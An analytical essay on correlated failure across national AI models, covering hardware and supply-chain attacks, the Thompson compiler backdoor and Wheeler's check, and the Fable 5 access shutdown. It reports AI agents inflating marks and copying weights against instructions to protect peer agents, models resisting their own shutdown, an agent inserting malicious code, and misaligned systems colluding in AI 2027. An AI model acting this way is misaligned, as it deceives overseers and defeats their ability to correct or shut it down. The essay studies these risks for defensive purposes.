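Cloud companies usually separate their customers' programs by putting each in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container software, which many cloud services use to give customers access to GPUs. A malicious container could break out and take full control of the machine, including any other customer's model on it. SC Media reported that Wiz expected about 37% of cloud environments to be vulnerable, based on an analysis of more than 100,000 of them. Two countries with completely different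 models could have shared this weakness if both rented Nvidia chips.

Some attacks corrupt memory by reading certain rows of cells very rapidly, which can make charge leak from neighbouring cells and turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues were the first to do this on a separate Nvidia graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the memory of one workstation card, and a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. Flipping one bit in a 16-bit number can multiply its value by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

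Memory attacks on GPUs still have important limits. Lin and colleagues had switched off the card's error correction. The attacker must also run programs on the same card as the victim, so ministries that own their machines and share them with nobody are much safer than ones that rent. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes three further attacks that researchers presented in April 2026, which can take over the whole computer. These also worked on workstation and gaming cards, while the leading AI chips use a different kind of memory. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google offered one of the teams a $600 reward, compared with up to $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome, which suggests that Google did not consider the danger great.

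### Tampering with tools that everyone installs

Someone who tampers with a common tool can hide the change and choose when to use it. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programmers a single interface to many companies' language models. The altered versions stole passwords and access keys. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts the package's monthly downloads at about 97 million and the stolen credentials at around 500,000.

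*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to an earlier one on Trivy, a program that developers use to scan software for security flaws. The next day the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) warned about LiteLLM. The UAE needed this warning even though it has its own national model, Falcon. A ministry that seeks diversity by consulting several national models might well connect to them through a package like LiteLLM, which would add a component that every model depends on.

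Attackers have reached other common tools in similar ways. At the end of 2022, a malicious package replaced one of PyTorch's components, and people who installed PyTorch's test version during a five-day period received it. In September 2025, a self-spreading program infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main source of JavaScript code, according to the US agency CISA.

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux. Someone had contributed useful work to the project for about two years, become one of its maintainers, and then hidden the backdoor in the files that build the program. It could have given the attacker access to a great many servers. Freund noticed it because logging in had become about half a second slower. By then, the altered versions had reached only some test releases of Linux.

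A backdoor is even more powerful in a compiler, because developers use compilers to build other programs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to a login program whenever it compiles one. It also adds the same trick to any new version of itself, so the backdoor survives even though nobody can find it in the source code. Engineers can expose the trick with a second, unrelated compiler, because the two should ultimately produce identical copies of the original compiler unless one has been tampered with. Diversity can therefore help engineers detect tampering as well as limit its spread.

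Most users also get open weights from one website, Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy for $12.93 billion on 3 September 2026. The site has more than 18 million registered developers and 200,000 organisations (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). National teams download foreign base models there and publish their own, so an attacker who replaced a popular file could reach many countries at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

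The purchase gives one company control over several layers, though it creates no new technical fault. Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips and their kernels, would also own the main distributor of open models and a popular library for running them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the deal as part of Nvidia's effort to increase its control over AI development tools. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports Nvidia's promise that Hugging Face would stay open and would not require developers to use Nvidia hardware. Nvidia also promised to strengthen the site's infrastructure, which could make attacks on it harder.

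### Which shared faults could cause a catastrophe

The danger of a shared fault depends mainly on whether it strikes several countries at once and whether an attacker can choose when.

| Fault | Countries affected together? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in one chip | No | A worse model or wrong answers in one country |
| Mistake in a training library | Yes | Models with the same slight bias |
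| Faulty kernel or compiler | Yes, after an update | Garbled answers, or agents that ignore some instructions |
| Memory bit flips | Rarely | A useless model, or control of one shared machine |
| Flaw in serving or container software | Yes, if an attacker exploits it widely | Stolen weights or hijacked agents |
| Backdoor in a common tool | Yes, whenever the attacker chooses | Mass theft, a wide outage or hijacked agents |

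Most accidental faults in the stack would cause an outage or a worse model. People notice an outage and can switch to manual control, though it is serious if hospitals or power grids have no manual fallback. Subtler faults last longer, but they become catastrophic only if many agents can take irreversible actions and nobody checks their work. The hypothetical kernel fault would cost three governments money, but the same fault in agents that manage electricity grids or interpret military warnings could do much more harm.

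What an attacker can do depends on which layer they compromise. Compute kernels handle only numbers, which each separately trained model uses differently. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal representations rarely transfer between models for this reason. An attacker could use a tampered kernel to disable many countries' models at once, but would find it much harder to make them all carry out the same specific act. Serving software handles the text of each request, so someone who controlled it could give every model the same false instructions, and text attacks often transfer. For joint sabotage, a backdoor in serving software is therefore probably more dangerous than one in a kernel.

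Some catastrophes require only one successful attack. An attacker who breaks into a single server and copies the weights of a powerful model can take as long as they need to remove its safeguards. If several national models run on the same flawed software, the attacker can use the same technique against any of them.

A misaligned AI system could exploit the same flaws as a human attacker. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. If such an attempt succeeded against a project like vLLM, one country's misaligned model could compromise the servers that run other countries' models. Even if those other models were well aligned, that would give little protection.

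### How much Google's and Huawei's chips add

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which shows that a developer can build leading models without Nvidia's chips or kernels. But Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centres and cloud customers, so a country that uses them to avoid depending on Nvidia comes to depend on another American company.

Huawei's Ascend is the main alternative outside American control. Its kernel software, CANN, takes the place of Nvidia's CUDA, so the flaw that Wiz found in Nvidia's container software would not affect an Ascend machine. But the two stacks share higher-level software. Many Ascend users write their models in PyTorch, train them with a modified Megatron and serve them with vLLM. A mistake in any of these programs that does not depend on the chip, such as the gradient-accumulation bug, could affect both Chinese and Western models.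 The hardware is not wholly separate either, as the research firm TechInsights reported in 2025 that it had found parts by TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Ascend chips.

The best evidence of large-scale training on Ascend comes from Huawei itself. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips, and a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend.

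DeepSeek, by contrast, trained V3, the base of Rakuten's Japanese model, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek tried to train a successor on Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend to run the model. Chinese developers often announce that a new model runs on Ascend from the day of its release, but they may have trained it on other chips.

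This difference matters because faults during training stay in the weights. A Chinese model that was trained on Nvidia chips and now runs on Ascend chips would be safe from a bad update to Nvidia's serving software, but it could still carry the effects of a fault in an Nvidia kernel used in training. Anyone who downloads the weights, including a Japanese or Saudi national team, would get those effects too.

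Ascend also has drawbacks as a safeguard. Fewer engineers outside China use CANN, so its rarer faults may take longer to find, much as Anthropic's tests missed its TPU bugs. And if most Chinese organisations moved to Ascend, CANN would become another monoculture within the country.

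## Whether a sound model can detect or stop a failing one

A model that runs on Ascend chips may keep working when a bad kernel disables every model running on Nvidia chips. Advocates of diversity assume that people elsewhere could then switch to the surviving model, use it to find the fault, or rely on it to resist AI systems that are no longer under human control.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

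On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models it had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of security partners. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls and that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. A US official confirmed the government's letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

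The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users, made up of over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

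Users lost little capability on the task that had alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. But it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws, so some security teams may have lost an ability they could not replace. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims.

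The episode was a mild test of whether users could switch to another model, because few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that firms whose software automatically adopts a supplier's newest model were more exposed. It also calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A wider order could also have cut foreigners off from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, leaving them with models from China, France and elsewhere.

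### How quickly a national model could take over

An agency that reaches its models through a common interface can redirect requests to another model in minutes. Making the replacement reliable takes longer, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. An agent that handles payments or medical records needs new tests before anyone relies on it for that work.

The national model also needs enough chips to take over from foreign models. Suppose it normally handles a tenth of a country's requests and foreign models handle the rest. If the foreign models become unavailable, it needs ten times its usual capacity to serve everyone. A government can pay for idle chips, or decide in advance to serve hospitals and grid operators first and make most other users wait.

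A country without a model could not have built one during the June cut. South Korea's five teams already had experienced engineers and government money, and they still took nearly five months from their selection in August 2025 to present their first models. The loss of quality would depend heavily on which model a government had backed. The Korean contest eliminated Motif 3, which outscored all three remaining models on an international performance index. National models may trail foreign ones even on questions about their own country. Chae and colleagues found that HyperCLOVA X did worse than GPT-4o on questions about Korea.

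A country that holds a model's weights is protected if access is withdrawn, whoever trained the model. An export order can't delete a copy of Qwen or Llama from a ministry's own machines, though it could stop updates and new chips. A country could therefore get much of this protection by downloading several foreign models and testing each one for its most important services. But if many governments chose the same backup, they would all move to one set of weights during the same crisis.

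Anthropic's customers learned within hours that Fable 5 was gone. But a model with a hidden fault keeps answering, so nobody switches to another model until someone notices the fault.

### How a second compiler exposes a backdoor

Software engineers can use one program to expose a hidden fault in another, as with the compiler backdoor that Ken Thompson described. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an attacker compromises it as follows:

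1. Add two passages to the compiler's source code. One recognises the login program and inserts a secret way in. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both passages.
2. Compile the altered source code once and install the resulting compiler.
3. Delete both passages from the source code. The installed compiler puts them back whenever anyone uses it to compile a new version of itself.

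Recompiling the clean source code doesn't help, because the compromised compiler does the recompiling. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a check called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler with a separate origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result, stage 1, has different machine code from the suspect compiler, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
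2. Compile the same source code again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, it and stage 1 are translations of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The suspect compiler's makers produced it by having it compile its own source code, so stage 2 should match it exactly. If the suspect compiler contains a backdoor that the source code lacks, stage 2 differs from it.

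The second compiler can be slow and inefficient, and can even have a backdoor of its own, as long as it does not tamper with this source code in the same way. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler formally proved that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the method detected.

### What the equivalent for AI models would need

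People can read a model's training program but, as with machine code, cannot easily tell from the weights what the model will do. To carry out a faithful equivalent of Wheeler's check, auditors would repeat the whole training run on unrelated software and chips, then compare the two sets of weights. They would need the exact training data, the order in which it was used and the random starting weights. Most developers don't publish enough for this, and a second run would cost about as much as the first.

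Even with a complete recipe, two training runs on different hardware would not produce matching weights. Chips round their results, different kernels add numbers in a different order, and training can magnify the tiny differences this creates. Wheeler's method works because a compiler gives the same output every time. With model weights, a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering, because untampered runs would differ too.

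A match would not prove the model safe either. It would show that the weights came from the published recipe, but if the training data in that recipe included a poisoned web page, repeating the training could plant the same backdoor.

Auditors could check short segments of a training run. A developer could give them two checkpoints saved a few hours apart and the data used between them. The auditors would repeat that segment on other hardware and check whether the result matched the second checkpoint within normal rounding error, although an attacker might hide a change smaller than that margin.

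Checking how a finished model runs is easier. Engineers can load the same weights into two unrelated serving programs on different chips and compare the probabilities for each next token. This would reveal a kernel that neglects the start of long texts, if the test texts were long enough. The check requires running the same model on different software and chips, so two governments with different models would have to exchange weights to check each other's.

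Comparing the answers of different models is easier but much noisier. Suppose two models ordinarily disagree on 5% of requests, and one has a backdoor that activates once in a million requests. In a million requests, reviewers would have to examine about 50,000 ordinary disagreements and one caused by the backdoor. If they checked only irreversible actions, and one request in a thousand involved such an action, they would have about 50 disagreements to examine. Comparison is therefore most practical for the few decisions that could do the most harm. It also needs models with different faults, since Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider.

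Models from other developers have helped to measure a known flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak scores low on one of the scale's four criteria, "capability gain", if weaker models can already do the same thing. However, Amazon's researchers had to find the bypass before anyone could compare models on it.

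### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

If two models are both misaligned, each might gain by hiding the other's faults. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people can prevent this even among systems far more capable than themselves. He developed the argument in a 2022 online post and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his design, several different systems propose answers, others check for errors or deception, and people decide. One honest checker can be enough to expose a plot.

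Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder. National models meet few of them unless somebody arranges it:

| Condition that hinders collusion | Do national models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many systems must take part | Not if two leading countries' models are enough |
| One defector ruins the plan | Only if some model has the job of reporting others |
| The systems have different histories and opposed aims | Partly, since many share text, base models or training methods |
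| Communication is narrow and controlled | Rarely, if the agents use the internet |
| Each system makes single decisions and sees little of what others do | No, if agents deal with each other repeatedly |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Doubtful, since many models recognise when they are being tested |

Drexler claims that some arrangements of untrustworthy systems are safe, so a critic could refute him only by showing that every arrangement fails. But he does not show that systems governments build separately and connect without much thought will check each other.

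Critics reply that much smarter systems will find ways to cooperate that their designers did not foresee. They might do it without exchanging messages, if each can predict what the other would choose. The systems don't need similar goals. Suppose two systems each value complete control at 1 and being shut down by people at 0. If they collude, they succeed with probability p and then draw lots for control, so each can expect p/2. A system that reports the other gets whatever reward r people can credibly promise. Colluding is better for each system if p/2 is greater than r. People can therefore discourage collusion by making it less likely to succeed or by making the reward more believable.

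Having more systems can also make the plan harder to hide. If each system independently has a 10% chance of exposing it, the plan stays secret 81% of the time with two systems and 12% of the time with twenty. But if similar training makes all twenty either keep the secret or expose it together, the plan stays secret 90% of the time. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the systems having independent dispositions, which national programmes may not provide.

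### The bargain in AI 2027

The best-known story of rival countries' AI systems making a deal is AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned. They negotiate a peace treaty for their governments and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the treaty. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals, and people eventually lose everything.

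In the other ending, the Americans slow down and make their system trustworthy, but China's remains misaligned. The American system helps its own side, but it wins by bargaining with the Chinese system, which betrays its own government in return for a share of resources in space.

AI 2027 shows how people could remove Drexler's safeguards themselves, though as a scenario it is not evidence that such a deal would happen. Only two systems need to agree, their governments put them in contact, and each could learn what the other wants by negotiating. A government that used its national model to negotiate with a rival's would create much the same situation.

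### What experiments on models protecting other models observed

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which studied models that protected other agents from shutdown. Its scenarios resemble the supervision that diversity is supposed to make possible. One tested whether a model would inflate the marks it gave to 20 of another agent's answers, which were bad enough that honest marks would have led to that agent's shutdown. In another, the model was told to move only files from 2025 or later off an old server. The other agent's weights on that server dated from 2024, so copying them broke the instruction.

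No instruction told the model to protect the other agent. Documents or a stored memory described their past work together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the models inferred the relationship from what they read during the task. Models protected cooperative agents most strongly but still protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present.

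The researchers were unsure of the cause. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported their suggestions that the models may be copying human loyalty, avoiding harm to others in general, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". The independent replication is evidence against AI solidarity, because its models protected human colleagues about as readily. It also found that when Kimi K2.5 copied weights against instructions, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict and justified the copying in 99% of cases. That figure is approximate because another model classified the reasoning. Smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 tended to protect the other agent more than larger ones did. If this holds more widely, a small national model could be a poor choice to supervise a bigger one.

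Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal leaves the supervisor without a report, but the supervisor knows the report is missing. An inflated mark could keep a failing model in service.

These tests varied how well the two agents had cooperated, but they do not show whether a model protects another developer's model as readily as one from its own developer. They also involved one model acting alone to help another, without any bargaining. The hundreds of agents that coordinated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face all came from OpenAI. Neither case shows that an American and a Chinese system would agree on a joint plan against people, but both are reasons for a government to test a foreign model before relying on it to report on other models.

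### When a surviving model lowers the risk

A surviving model needs to be about as capable as the failing one for some jobs but not for others. Wheeler's second compiler could be far worse than the one it checked, and a modest model can check that an official approved a large payment. But finding a backdoor that a stronger system wrote, or defending a power grid against that system, probably takes similar skill and computing power.

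Access is as much a political problem as a technical one. A French model could detect a failure in Korea's only if it could monitor what the Korean model does, and Korean officials would then have to act on the warning. But governments build national models largely to keep sensitive data away from foreigners. Korea may therefore be least willing to give access to the foreign models best placed to catch faults that its own engineers would miss.

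The time available to respond varies widely. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of receiving the order, while its earlier compiler fault went undiagnosed for weeks. If a failure spreads faster than officials can confirm it and switch systems, the backup must already be running and have the authority to take over or stop the failing model's actions. When a single failure can cause a catastrophe, as with an engineered pathogen, a sound model elsewhere can only help contain the damage.

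The surviving model must also be free of the fault that disabled the others, which is hard to confirm during an emergency. If it had the same backdoor as a failed model, switching to it would restore service only until the attacker sent the trigger phrase again.

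## How to make national models fail more independently, and what it costs

A national model is unlikely to survive a fault that disables others unless its developers build it differently in ways that affect how it fails. The easiest changes, such as post-training a popular base model again, probably help the least.

### Which differences matter most

The clearest ranking of the options comes from image recognition. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers. They paired a standard model with others of similar accuracy and counted the pictures that only one model of the pair got right. The count rose as the other model differed from the standard one in these ways, from least effect to most:

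1. new random starting weights
2. different training settings
3. a different architecture
4. a different training objective
5. a different, large dataset

The standard model was right on 76.5% of pictures and its most different partner on 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. A model trained on separately collected data was better than the standard model at man-made objects and worse at nature. But the models with different data often had a different objective too, and only two models differed in objective alone. The study therefore shows that changing data and objective together matters most, but it is weaker evidence about which of the two matters more.

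**Training data.** The experiments by Bommasani and colleagues isolated the effect of shared training data and generally found that it increased joint failure, but they tested only small classifiers. The evidence for language models is less direct. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four developers made similar errors about writing systems and attributes the errors to shared web text, but developers also use similar post-training, which could also have contributed. Spiro lists overlapping text, training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons for language models' shared forecasting errors, but does not test which matters.

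To make its training data more distinct, a national team would have to replace much of its Common Crawl text with material that other teams lack, such as court records, broadcasts and schoolbooks. Few countries have enough of this material. The team would also have to avoid training on other models' answers.

**Objectives and reinforcement learning.** The best evidence here is behavioural. Ten other models learned unsafe shortcuts from a memory of well-rated work, but Claude did not. Something in Anthropic's training probably prevented it, though the test can't show what.

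*LLMBoost* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which adds models one at a time and trains each to reduce the group's remaining error in predicting the next token. Its theorem shows that adding a model with a suitable weight lowers the group's expected squared error. National teams could use this method only if they gave each other access to their models. Each new model would also be trained to correct the others, so it would not necessarily be reliable on its own.

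**Architecture.** In the image study, models with different architectures had different strengths, but those strengths weren't tied to particular subjects. In Kim and colleagues' study of language models, a shared base architecture explained only a little of the agreement on wrong answers. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. It attributes the incomplete overlap to differences in architecture and training, but the comparison can't separate the two.

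**Software and chips.** Using different software and chips helps most against a faulty kernel or a bad update, and least against ordinary mistakes, because a correct kernel gives nearly the same result on any chip. It is also the cheapest option, since a government can run the same weights on two unrelated sets of software and chips without training another model.

### What one dataset can teach several models

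Countries that can't collect separate data might still hope to train models that make different mistakes using the same data. Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold study when this is possible in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They consider a training method that must produce k accurate classifiers from one dataset. The chance that all k get the same case wrong should be about as small as if each had learned from its own independent dataset.

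All k classifiers can fail on a case because the dataset contains nothing like it, or because the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, turned out badly. Retraining on the same data helps only with the second kind of failure.

The main theorem covers training methods whose answers depend mainly on their random choices and hardly at all on the data sample they receive. If such a method usually gets a case right, then for most datasets the chance that k separate runs all get it wrong has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with k.

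The chance that one run gets the case wrong is q, which must be below one half. In this theorem only, ρ is the largest chance that two runs with the same random choices but different datasets disagree about a case. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the dataset is one for which the chance that all k runs fail is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. If q is 0.10, ρ is 0.01 and there are five models, this limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining datasets, which could be as many as one in ten.

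Methods this stable need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is usually more practical to collect k times as much data, split it into k parts and train one model on each.

They also prove that no training method can make up for missing information. If one record in a million describes a certain kind of emergency, a random collection of a million records has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With five million records the chance falls to 0.7%, and reducing it to one in a million takes about fourteen million records. If countries train their models on the same collection and it contains no example, all of those models may fail in that emergency.

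An appendix extends the argument to shared base models. Suppose nine in ten base models are good, and each national adaptation of a good base fails on a given case 5% of the time. The tenth has a blind spot, and each adaptation of it fails 55% of the time. Any one adaptation then fails 10% of the time on average. Five adaptations of one base all fail about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.001% for five models on separate bases. Repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally remove the blind spot.

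The theorems apply to yes-or-no classification, with every record drawn at random from one fixed population, and the paper reports no experiments. Real national corpora differ systematically, which could make errors more independent than the theory assumes. But two teams that both start from Common Crawl are closer to the single-dataset case. Cohen and colleagues leave training objectives that directly penalise shared errors to future work.

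### Choosing models by how they fail

A government that buys models can choose ones whose errors overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' answers. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. When two answers have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two answers and C(xy) is the size when they are compressed together, the distance between them is:

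(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Tieman and Markou also scrambled the order of the bytes in each answer and measured the distances again. They then removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled copies explained, which left differences in how the models arrange text.

These differences helped predict shared mistakes on ten separate exams. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs of models and 0.086 for the most distant. Distance in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). After the researchers allowed for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared mistakes was only −0.22. It was negative on all ten exams but clearly different from zero on only four. A ministry could use the test to shortlist closed models. If passing the test became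 a condition of purchase, suppliers might change their models' writing style without changing their mistakes.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a way to choose a group of models by estimating how their errors depend on each other. Like Chen's prediction of how often all models fail at once, the method assumes that hidden scores behind the answers are correlated across models. A weaker model can be the better addition if it fails on different questions from the models already chosen.

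This approach suits everyday errors better than rare disasters. Chen's prediction, for example, was well below the number of problems that every model failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that more data can worsen reliability guarantees based on such a fitted model, because the estimate becomes more precise around the wrong value. They recommend measuring how often the systems fail together and calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements.

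The benefit of adding more models also shrinks quickly. *The Universe of Universes* (Franklin and Jain, 2026) uses a formula for how many independent models a group is worth: N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is again their pairwise correlation. Chen's results on easier questions suggest a ρ of about 0.41 for models from different countries. At that correlation, five models are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and fifty are worth 2.4. The formula measures the benefit of averaging answers, not the chance that every model fails.

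### What a separate model costs

Separate models are usually weaker, even on questions about their own country or region. Chae and colleagues gave ten models an exam on Norwegian life. GPT-4o answered 95% of the questions correctly. AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3, built for the Nordic languages, got 61%, the same as the Korean HyperCLOVA X and the Thai Typhoon. Native speakers also rated how well the models' answers to other questions suited Norwegian culture, and gave GPT-4o 5.0 out of 5 and the Nordic model 1.8. China was the exception. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85% on the Chinese exam, and GPT-4o scored 82%. These models are old, and only 15 people rated the answers across all six languages.

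A weaker model can be a worse second opinion even if its errors are less correlated with the main model's. Suppose a government's main model is American and wrong on 5% of questions. The government can check it against a rival American model that is equally accurate or against its own national model, which is wrong on 15%. The correlations below are rough estimates based on Chen's easier questions, and they assume that models from rival companies in one country are as alike as models from a single company.

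| Second model | ρ with the main model | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rival, 5% errors | 0.53 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| National model, 15% errors | 0.41 | 3.9% | 12.1% |

The rival American model would expose about twice as many of the main model's mistakes as the national model would, with far fewer false alarms. The national model would match the rival on joint errors only if its error rate fell to about 7.7%. The national model would still be valuable if a foreign government cut off access to both American models.

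Separate programmes also divide money and skilled staff. South Korea's 200 billion won for five teams is about $27 million each if split equally. The government's later programme for a more advanced model has a budget more than twenty times the full 200 billion won. Every team needs its own people to test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and monitor the model in use, and these specialists are scarce.

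National teams do not always publish evidence of this work. Chae and colleagues tested national models from six developers. Four had published technical reports that discussed safety, but it was unclear whether those measures carried over to later versions. The Thai and Swedish developers had documented no safety measures, and their models were easier to jailbreak than the American model they adapted. When one model's failure is enough to cause harm, each extra developer adds a risk that better diversity does not offset.

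National programmes may also speed up competition. A government that sees a rival's model improving has a reason to release its own sooner and test it less. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same countries would have moved without national programmes.

### Diversity without national models

A country can get some of the same protection from several developers at home. Their models may still share many mistakes, as the three American models did in Spiro's forecasting study. But developers in one country can differ greatly in security and behaviour, as Claude's results in the attack contest and the memory test showed. For another country that relies on those developers, the main weakness is political, because one export order could cover every American model.

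A single service can also combine models from different families. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested three arrangements of agents, and in all of them, replacing one of two identical models with a different one made failures less correlated, whether or not the replacement came from another company. A ministry could therefore start with two suitable open-weight models on its own machines, though it would have to check that they weren't built from the same base model.

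Combining models works best when something can check their answers. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) uses five small open-weight models to improve machine-learning programs. In each round, every model writes a program, and the system runs and scores them all and selects the best. The models also see a log of recent programs that crashed, so they can avoid repeating one another's mistakes. National teams could similarly exchange incident reports, even if they keep their model weights secret.

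There is no way to score advice on a diplomatic crisis before the government acts on it, and voting is a poor substitute, as the Colombian law test showed. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from basing answers on reliable sources.

Fallbacks that do not use AI are likely to fail for different reasons than AI models do. An ordinary program that blocks large payments without an official's signature would still work if a faulty kernel made every AI agent stop following the rule. Grid operators who can switch power by hand give similar protection, as long as they practise. These fallbacks can't replace a model's broader skills, but they can cover the few actions that would do irreversible harm. For those actions, they are probably cheaper and more independent than another language model.

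### One Western AGI project or several

Some people want fewer developers. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single project, probably with heavy US government involvement, could pool resources, give spies and hackers fewer targets and reduce racing between Western companies. It could also concentrate power and limit innovation. Its effect on competition with China is uncertain, because a larger American lead might ease the race or might lead China to speed up.

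Forethought, the research organisation that published the analysis, says the overall balance is very unclear but tentatively opposes a merger because of the risk of concentrated power. It recommends improving whichever arrangement comes about rather than trying to create a single project.

Correlated failure matters to both sides, though it is not the reason for that verdict. Several projects would guard against a hidden flaw better than one only if their models failed differently, and shared training text and methods make that less likely. Some critics of multiple projects compare each one to a draw from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs, so more draws make at least one misaligned AI more likely. This argument is decisive only if a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

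Others hope that one good project could improve the rest. If one company showed that it could build AI safely and still compete, its rivals would lose their excuse for not doing the same, and that would reduce the failure rate of every model.

A proposed compromise would have one project do all the pre-training and safety testing, and let more than five companies fine-tune and sell the results. This would spread power more widely, but it has the same weakness as Project Tapestry, except that the models would belong to different companies instead of different countries.

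Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers an even larger merger, in which governments would develop AGI together, and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft treaty. Such a project could bring scarce safety staff together and ease competition between its members, but they might all depend on one model. The project could reduce that danger by training two models on separate data with different methods. This would provide forced diversity without a separate programme in every country.
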